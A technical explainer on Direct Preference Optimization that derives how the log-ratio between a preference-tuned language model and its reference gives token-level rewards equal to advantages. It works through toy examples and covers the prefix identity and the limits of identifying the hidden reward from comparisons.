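# Implicit token-level rewards in preference-trained language models, and their use in search

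## What are preference training, DPO and token-by-token generation?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO doesn't train a separate scoring model, but comparing the trained model with the one it started from still gives a score for any text, based on how much more probable training has made that text. The same comparison gives a score for each word or part of a word, and researchers have used these scores to look for errors in text and to steer a model while it writes.

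### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt and the tokens written so far form the prefix. Given a prefix, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The answer ends when the program draws the vocabulary's special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

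The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and the last token is the end-of-text token. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. Logarithms turn the product into a sum (here −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41), so any quantity that depends on the log-probability of an answer splits into one term per token.

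Language models usually acquire these probabilities in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good responses to instructions. After both, a model can still write unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe text. Preference training comes next. It starts from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and produces the tuned model, $\pi$.

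### From comparisons to rewards

Each record in preference training data holds a prompt, an answer that a person preferred and an answer that the person rejected. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of good answers, but they do not record how much better the preferred answer was.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the scale. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a real number, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two rewards:

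$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so we can learn only the differences between those rewards from comparisons.

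RLHF fits these hidden rewards directly, with an explicit reward model (a language model with an added output layer that gives one score to a text), and then looks for a language model whose answers score well. A language model that chased the score alone could drift into strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model behind:

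$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers the new model generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The positive coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

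### The optimum, and how to invert it

If the new model may be any probability distribution at all over answers, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal model $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. The objective for any candidate $\pi$ can be rearranged as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

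A toy example shows how $\beta$ affects the optimal model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference model writes A 80 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.8 for A and $0.2 \times e \approx 0.544$ for B, so $Z \approx 1.344$ and the optimal model writes B about 40 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes B about 65 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never writes A.

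For real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by brute force. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, and the sum runs over all of them and over answers of every other length too. DPO gets round the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

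*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) prints the last term as $-Z(x)$, which is a slip. The toy case confirms the correct version. For B, the log-ratio is $\log(0.405/0.2) \approx 0.705$ and $\log Z \approx 0.295$, which add up to B's reward of 1. For A, the log-ratio is −0.295, so the sum is 0.

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt. The intractable quantity therefore cancels, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards.

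### The DPO loss

What remains is a prediction of human preferences from the probabilities of two language models. DPO trains the tuned model to make that prediction well, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

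where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and the average runs over the comparisons in the data. The quantity

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the implicit reward of the answer. Anyone who holds both models can compute it for any text. Training changes only the tuned model; the reference model stays fixed as the yardstick.

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss gives each answer in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. Each training step then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly by a margin of 3, and rises to about 0.95 when they rank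 it wrongly by the same margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

Beta also determines how much the probabilities must change to produce a given implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their own DPO training. At that value, if tuning makes the preferred answer twenty times as probable and the rejected answer half as probable, their implicit rewards are about 0.30 and −0.07. Those rewards imply a probability of only 59 per cent that the human would choose the preferred answer.

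Preferred answers often end up with negative implicit rewards. In a 2024 experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found that when DPO training followed supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell, while the gap between them widened. They point out that, averaged over text that the reference model writes, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so one should expect the implicit rewards of those answers to fall. A negative implicit reward therefore does not by itself indicate a bad answer, and implicit rewards are useful mainly for comparing answers to the same prompt.

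In principle, restricting rewards to log-ratios loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. Under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent rewards contains one that has the form of a log-ratio. But this theorem only covers which rewards a log-ratio can express. A real network, trained for a limited time on limited comparisons, may not be the exact optimum for the reward people had in mind, in which case its implicit reward is an estimate of unknown quality.

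### Generation as a decision process

So far we have treated an answer as a single object. Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of choices, and text generation can be described that way too. The state $s$ is the prefix, and the action $a$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because adding $a$ to $s$ always produces the same new prefix. Zhang notes that a system that calls outside tools can break this determinism, because the prefix then includes tool outputs that may vary. The process ends with the end-of-text token. Each step has a reward $r(s,a)$. In RLHF, this reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward for the complete answer.

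Three further quantities describe how good a position is. The first, $Q$, is the worth of writing a particular token: the immediate reward plus the value of the prefix that results. With $s'$ for the prefix $s$ followed by $a$,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s').$$

The soft value $V$ is the worth of the prefix before the choice of token:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

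with $V = 0$ once the text has ended. The advantage is the difference between them,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and it measures how much better a token is than the soft value of the prefix it follows.

When the reward arrives only at the end, the value $V$ of a prefix is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ over the complete continuations that the reference model would write from that prefix. This follows from substituting the first definition into the second repeatedly until every branch ends. At the prompt, the average is $Z(x)$, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancelled from the DPO loss, is the soft value of the prompt.

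A soft value differs from an ordinary average. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to finish a prefix with either of two tokens, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, but the soft value is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 with $\beta = 0.1$. The soft value is higher because it is based on the expected reward a tuned model could get from the prefix, minus the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty has little weight, so the soft value is close to the reward of the best continuation. At $\beta = 1$, the token that leads to a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.38, and the other has an advantage of −0.62.

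These formulas follow *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), which places the reference model inside the definition of $V$. *From r to Q* and *Weak-to-Strong Search* instead add $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to $Q$ and leave the reference model out of the formula for $V$. Both conventions give the same soft values $V$ but different values of $Q$ and $Q - V$, so their formulas cannot be mixed.

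### One action or many?

Best-of-N search generates N complete answers and keeps the one that scores highest, so a reward for whole answers is enough. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring ones at each step, so it needs scores for unfinished text.

The derivation of DPO provides a reward only for whole answers. It treats the prompt as the situation and the entire answer as one action, a setup that reinforcement learning calls a contextual bandit. But the tuned model chooses one token at a time, and in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues set out to remove this mismatch.

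The objective itself is not where the trouble lies. Brown and colleagues show that the KL penalty on a whole answer equals the expected sum of the penalties on its tokens, so the two descriptions pose the same optimisation problem. Nor is there any difficulty in splitting the implicit reward, since a log-ratio of products is a sum of log-ratios:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

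It is unclear what the separate terms mean, because the labelers compared finished answers, not individual tokens, and the DPO loss depends only on the totals. For example, a two-token answer with an implicit reward of 0.4 could have terms of 0.2 and 0.2, or of 3.0 and −2.6, and the loss would be the same. The derivation for whole answers gives no reason to treat either pair of numbers as a measure of how good each token is.

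## How does a comparison of whole answers define a reward for each token?

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO again, this time treating each token as an action. The loss is the same, so training doesn't change, but the new derivation gives each token's term a meaning. If the tuned model is exactly optimal for some token-level reward, then beta times a token's log-ratio is that token's advantage.

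### From token rewards back to the DPO loss

The derivation begins by supposing that every token has a hidden reward $r(s,a)$ and that people judge an answer by the sum. Write $s_1$ for the prompt, $a_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer, $s_t$ for the prefix before that token and $s_{T+1}$ for the finished text. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_{t} r(s_t^l, a_t^l)\Big),$$

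where the superscripts mark the preferred and the rejected answer. Both answers start from the same prompt and both run to their end.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), whose method builds on this derivation, explicitly assumes that an answer's reward can be split into token rewards. This is a weak assumption. A prefix contains everything written so far, so one can always give the whole reward to the last token and zero to the others, as RLHF does. Many other splits are possible, and the derivation works for any of them.

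Next we need the optimal token probabilities. Suppose we are at a prefix $s$ and already know the soft value of every longer prefix. Choosing probabilities for the next token is then the same problem as choosing probabilities for whole answers, except that $Q(s,a)$ takes the place of the answer's reward. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

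Dividing by $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities sum to one, which is what $Z(x)$ did for whole answers. If we work backwards from the ends of all possible answers, this formula gives the optimal probabilities at every prefix. Taking logarithms,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).$$

So the log-ratio is an advantage. But $Q$ includes everything that happens after the token, and the preference model is about $r$. The definition of $Q$, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, which is known as the Bellman equation, connects the two. Rafailov and colleagues invert it, which just means solving it for the reward: $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. Replacing $Q(s,a)$ with $V(s)$ plus the scaled log-ratio and rearranging gives

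$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The token reward on the left is the token's immediate reward plus the change in the text's soft value from adding the token. In RLHF, the immediate reward is zero for every token but the last, so the token reward for all earlier tokens equals the change in soft value.

Now add up the hidden rewards along an answer:

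$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) - V(s_{T+1}).$$

In the sum, the soft value of each intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the end of the text is zero, so the only value left is $V(s_1)$, the soft value of the prompt. This is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the preference model, leaving only the two sums of log-ratios. If we replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and minimize the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences, we get exactly the DPO loss again.

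The telescoping step holds for every possible answer, including answers that an optimal model would almost never write. DPO needs this, because its loss applies the formula to rejected answers as well as preferred ones. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning in general, which they called path consistency:

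$$V^*(s) - \gamma V^*(s') = r(s,a) - \tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Here $\tau$ corresponds to beta, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Their objective rewards the model for keeping its choices random, while the RLHF objective penalizes it for moving away from a reference model. A follow-up method called Trust-PCL, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, extended the idea to a penalty on relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: any policy and value function that satisfy the equation at every state and action must be optimal. They took the rewards from the environment and trained the policy and value function to satisfy the equation, whereas DPO treats the rewards as the unknown and solves for them.

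### A two-token example

The token rewards can be worked out by hand in a small example. Suppose the vocabulary is {a, b}, every answer is exactly two tokens long, the reference model chooses each token with probability 1/2, and beta is 1. Suppose also that the answers aa, ab, ba and bb have rewards of ln 4, ln 2, 0 and 0, given only after the second token. The exponentials of these rewards are 4, 2, 1 and 1.

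We work backward from the end of the answer. After a first token a, the reference model is equally likely to produce the ending that gives 4 or the one that gives 2, so the soft value is the logarithm of their average, ln 3. After a first token b, both endings give 1, so the soft value is ln 1 = 0. At the prompt, the average of all four numbers is 2, so the soft value is ln 2.

The optimal model writes *a* first with probability 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, and *b* with probability 0.25. The token rewards are therefore ln(0.75/0.5) = ln 1.5 for *a* and ln(0.25/0.5) = −ln 2 for *b*. These equal the changes in soft value, ln 3 − ln 2 and 0 − ln 2. After *a*, the optimal model writes *a* again with probability 2/3 and *b* with probability 1/3, which gives token rewards of ln(4/3) and ln(2/3). After *b*, it gives both tokens equal probability, as the reference model does, so both token rewards are 0.

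| Answer | Reward | First token reward | Second token reward | Sum | Reward minus V(prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ab | 0.693 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| bb | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The last two columns agree, as the telescoping sum requires. The gap between aa and ba is 1.386 whether one uses the rewards or the sums, so in both cases the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose aa over ba 80 per cent of the time.

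Nobody in this example judged a first token, but the opening a has a positive token reward because, weighted exponentially, the answers that start with it do better than the answers to the prompt as a whole. A token reward compares a token with the alternatives at the same prefix, so the second token of ab can have a reward of −0.405 while the second tokens of ba and bb have 0, even though ab is a better answer than either. The first token's reward already includes the loss from choosing b. A zero late in an answer may mean only that the choice at that point made no difference.

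### Which rewards can log-ratios represent?

The derivation assumed that the tuned model is optimal for the hidden reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove two results about when a language model can satisfy this assumption.

By Lemma 1, if the reference model and beta are fixed, each token reward function $r$ has exactly one optimal value function $Q$, and each function $Q$ comes from exactly one $r$. The main text of the paper mentions only "mild assumptions" for this result, but the appendix lists them. Adding a token to a prefix must produce exactly one new prefix. The prefixes must form a tree, so that no series of tokens leads back to an earlier prefix. Every answer must end, with a value of zero afterwards.

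Getting from $Q$ to $r$ takes only the subtraction $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. For the opposite direction, suppose two different reward functions had the same $Q$. Because the tree is finite, we can find a prefix and a token where they differ but after which they never differ again. From there on the soft values are identical, so the Bellman equation gives two different values of $Q$ at that token, which contradicts the supposition. (The appendix omits the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ from its Bellman equation. The term would be the same for both reward functions, so the argument survives.)

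*IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for learning from demonstrations, already included a map of this kind from $Q$-functions to rewards, with a proof that it is one-to-one for a fixed policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that the earlier work required a discount factor below 1, while RLHF typically uses no discounting. The tree structure of text makes discounting unnecessary here, because each token makes the text longer and so the backward calculation always ends.

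Theorem 1 goes from values to language models. Its claim is that for any token reward function $r$ there is a language model $\pi$ whose log-ratios,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s),$$

are equivalent to $r$. Two token reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by the change in some function $\Phi$ of the prefix:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

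This is potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Almost all of the proof consists of noticing that the token reward equation above has exactly this form, with the soft value $V$ as $\Phi$.

Rafailov and colleagues add that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences between answers. Over a complete answer, shaping adds $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the prompt. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but a difference in $\Phi$ between the ends of the answers would change the predicted preference. Their definition of equivalence allows such a difference, but the theorem rules it out by requiring the value of every finished text to be zero.

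The shaping result has a precursor in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023), which inverts the same optimality formula to get a reward from demonstrations. Watson and colleagues train a policy to copy an expert, take $\alpha \log(q/p)$ as the reward (with $q$ the copying policy, $p$ a fixed prior policy and $\alpha$ in the role of beta), and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning with that reward. They call the reward "coherent" because the copied policy is already optimal for it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't start by undoing what the policy has learned, and *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to much larger imitation-trained models for that reason. Watson and colleagues want the reward to be zero in states far from the demonstrations, so they design their networks to make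 the policy fall back to the prior there, whereas the DPO loss has no term with this effect.

### Do people judge rewards or advantages?

Another precursor, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), argues that people compare two pieces of behavior by their advantages rather than their total rewards. Imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Two short clips, neither of which reaches the goal, have the same total reward, yet people will prefer a clip that moves towards the goal over one that moves away, and advantages capture this difference. The paper therefore replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model with a sum of advantages. Since the advantage in its setting is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, a policy can learn from comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. The paper shows that DPO is the special case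 in which each clip is a single action (a whole answer) and both clips start from the same state.

The two accounts predict the same choices between complete answers to one prompt. The sum of an answer's advantages telescopes to its reward minus $V(s_1)$, which is the same for both answers. For unfinished text, the accounts can predict different choices. If two partial answers stop at different prefixes, the sums of their advantages also include the soft values of those prefixes, which need not be equal. Rafailov and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about learning any token reward to comparisons between complete answers to the same prompt.

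### In what sense are the logits Q*?

The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", means that the model's logits are the optimal $Q$-values, written $Q^*$. Logits are a network's raw outputs, one number per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. The claim is true with two qualifications.

The first concerns which $Q$. It has to be the version that Rafailov and colleagues use, which includes the reference model:

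$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s).$$

With this definition the optimal policy is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(\tilde Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$, which is exactly a softmax of $\tilde Q/\beta$. The $Q$ used elsewhere here does not work in its place. Suppose two tokens are equally good, so that $Q$ is the same for both, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The optimal model leaves those probabilities alone, and its logits differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. That difference reflects how common the tokens are and has nothing to do with reward. (The same mixture of definitions explains an oddity in the paper, which calls the log-ratio "precisely" the optimal advantage. Under its own definition, $\tilde Q - V$ equals $\beta \log \pi^*$, without the reference model. The statement is right for $Q - V$.)

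The other qualification is that adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities fix $\tilde Q$ only up to one unknown constant per prefix. With $\ell$ for the logits of a model that generates text by an ordinary softmax,

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \beta\, \ell(s,a) + c(s).$$

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the constant corresponds to the shaping function $\Phi$. Changing the constant can move reward between tokens quite freely. The model in the example has beta 1 and a uniform reference, and its logits are ln 3 and 0 for the first token, and 0 and 0 for the second token after b. If we treat these logits as $\tilde Q$ and invert the Bellman equation, the opening b earns a reward of 0 and each second token after it earns 0.69. If we add 2 to both logits after b, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the opening b earns −2 and each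 second token after it earns 2.69.

Logits alone are therefore a poor measure of reward. Token log-ratios avoid this problem. Normalizing the probabilities subtracts $V(s)$, which contains the same constant as $\tilde Q$, so the constant cancels. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the part that reflects how common the token is, leaving the advantage.

### The prefix identity

So far everything has rested on a tuned model that is optimal for the reward people had in mind. Part of the result needs no such condition. Take any two language models $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the same vocabulary, however anyone trained them, and treat the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ as the reward of a complete answer. Then for every prefix $y_{\le t}$,

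$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, x, y_{\le t}\Big].$$

The left side is the running total of token rewards, and the right side is the soft value of the prefix, calculated with the model's own answer rewards. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* by induction from the last token backwards.

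There is also a quick proof. The quantity inside the average, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, is the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which splits into a ratio for the prefix and a ratio for the rest of the answer. The prefix is given, so its ratio comes outside the average. The average of the remaining ratio is

$$\sum_{\text{rest}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})} = \sum_{\text{rest}} \pi(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t}) = 1.$$

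Only the ratio for the prefix remains, and beta times its logarithm is the left side. The proof requires only that the probabilities of all continuations sum to one and that the reference model gives some probability to anything the other model might write, so it holds however the model was trained. Yuan and colleagues use this to train without the paired answers that DPO needs. They fit the same log-ratio to labels that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and the running totals are still soft values.

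In the two-token example, the implicit rewards of aa and ab are ln 2 and 0. Their exponentials, 2 and 1, average 1.5, which matches the running total of ln 1.5 after a. This total is less than the soft value of the prefix, ln 3, by the soft value of the prompt, ln 2. With a perfectly trained model, the running total measures how much the soft value has risen or fallen since the prompt.

Now suppose that training went wrong and the model has the two letters reversed in the first position. It opens with b 75 per cent of the time, follows b with a in two thirds of cases, and follows an opening a with either letter equally often. The running total after b is ln 1.5. The model's own rewards for ba and bb are ln 2 and 0, and the logarithm of the average of their exponentials is also ln 1.5. The identity holds exactly even though the model prefers the opening that people like less.

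### If every language model is optimal for some reward, what has DPO shown?

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from Lemma 1 that a language model is always the optimal $Q$-function for some reward. An obvious objection is that this makes the claim empty. For example, if a model is fine-tuned only on legal contracts, its log-ratios against the original model are also perfect advantages, for a reward that favors sounding like a contract.

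The objection is right about the bare claim. Hejna and colleagues had already proved a version of it for their own method. If the reward for each token is the log-ratio of any model $\pi$, the objective for another model $\pi'$ reduces to minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi'$ and $\pi$, so the best $\pi'$ is $\pi$ itself. (Hejna and colleagues use $\alpha \log \pi$, without a reference model, but the argument is the same.) They call an advantage function consistent if it is optimal for some reward, and they state that their method learns a consistent advantage function from any amount of preference data, however small. More data only improves the estimate of people's actual reward.

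The consistency is still useful because it makes a running total of token rewards a coherent forecast of the model's own final score, so the scores of unfinished and finished text are always consistent with each other. A separately trained network for scoring prefixes does not guarantee this. But the consistency comes from the arithmetic of probabilities, which cannot ensure that the final score matches human judgement. That depends on the comparisons and on how well training fitted them.

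Yuan and colleagues seem to draw more from the identity than it supports. They prove that the soft value of a prefix lies between the plain average of the final rewards and their maximum, approaching the average when beta is very large and the maximum when it is very small. Common sampling methods estimate the average, which they expect to be too low because a weak model may fail to find solutions that exist, or use the maximum, which they expect to be too high. A quantity in between could therefore be more accurate than either. The inequality is correct, but all three quantities are defined by the log-ratio model's own rewards, and if those rewards are wrong, lying between the average and the maximum does not make the soft value accurate. The limits also assume that the answer rewards stay fixed as beta changes, whereas for a given pair of models, changing beta only multiplies all three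 quantities by the same factor.

The identity partly settles how to split one total between two tokens. In the example, ab has a total of 0, made up of 0.405 and −0.405. A split of 0 and 0 would give the same total, but the first a and the b after it would then each need a probability of one half. That would leave one half for a second a, and the total for aa would fall from 0.693 to 0. Changing the split within one answer always changes the total of some other answer. The totals of all possible answers to a prompt therefore determine how they are divided among the tokens, although the hidden reward behind those totals could still have many forms.

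Real training data contain only a handful of answers to each prompt, so they leave most of the totals undetermined. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting token scores as "weakly identified" because many ways of dividing credit among the tokens fit the recorded outcomes equally well. The division that training happens to reach may reward formatting that merely tends to accompany correct answers. Their remedy keeps the log-ratio, which they do not blame for the problem, and changes the training objective. At every prefix, they train the running total, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict whether the finished answer will be correct.

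## When does preference data determine the token rewards?

The complaint that token scores are "weakly identified" uses a term from economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. For token rewards, the answer depends on which of three token-level quantities we mean.

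The hidden reward $r(s,a)$ is the reward people had in mind for that token. The advantage $A(s,a)$ follows from the hidden rewards once we fix beta and a reference model. The fitted log-ratio is the only one of the three we can compute, and it comes from two trained models. Comparisons of whole answers never determine the hidden reward, but under ideal conditions they determine the advantage. If training also finds the optimum, the fitted log-ratio equals the advantage.

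### Why the hidden reward stays hidden

In the two-token example, all of the reward arrived after the second token. Suppose instead that people give ln 2 for an opening a, another ln 2 for a second a after it, and nothing for any other token. The totals for aa, ab, ba and bb are still ln 4, ln 2, 0 and 0, so people make the same choices between answers. The log-ratios don't change either. The soft value after an opening a drops from ln 3 to ln 1.5 because ln 2 has already arrived, but $Q$ for the opening a is still ln 2 + ln 1.5 = ln 3.

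These two reward functions differ by potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ = ln 2 at the prefix a and zero everywhere else. Shaping adds a bonus on entering a prefix and subtracts it on leaving. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping or multiplying them all by a positive constant can make the policy worse. For example, if every "therefore" earned a bonus of 0.1 that was never subtracted, a policy could increase its total reward by repeating the word.

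Each prefix of a text has only one history, so we can write any change to the token rewards as shaping by letting $\Phi(s)$ be the total of the changes up to $s$. The change doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt if $\Phi$ has the same value at the end of every answer. Before the end, $\Phi$ can take any value, so the comparisons leave one number per unfinished prefix undetermined.

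Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behavior, has the same problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose objective rewards randomness. They prove that for any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward function for which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is its value function. The policy alone therefore gives no information about the values. Their counting argument also applies to the example, which has three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, a and b) with two possible tokens at each, and so six token rewards. The optimal probabilities supply only one independent number per prefix, which leaves three degrees of freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometrics, where Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published it in 2002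 for models of people making sequences of choices.

Cao and colleagues find conditions that make the reward identifiable, but none of them applies to text. If the same agent acts in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules or discount rates, its reward can be identified up to a constant. In text generation, however, the transition rule is always to append the chosen token, and RLHF normally uses no discounting. Another approach assumes that the reward for an action does not depend on when it happens. This requires every state to be reachable after some common number of steps, but a three-token prefix can only occur after three tokens.

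Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the corresponding result for comparisons. Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward, except for shaping with a potential that is constant across starting states and arbitrary changes to transitions that can never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for observed behavior to continuous states and actions, again leaving only shaping and changes in places the optimal policy never visits.

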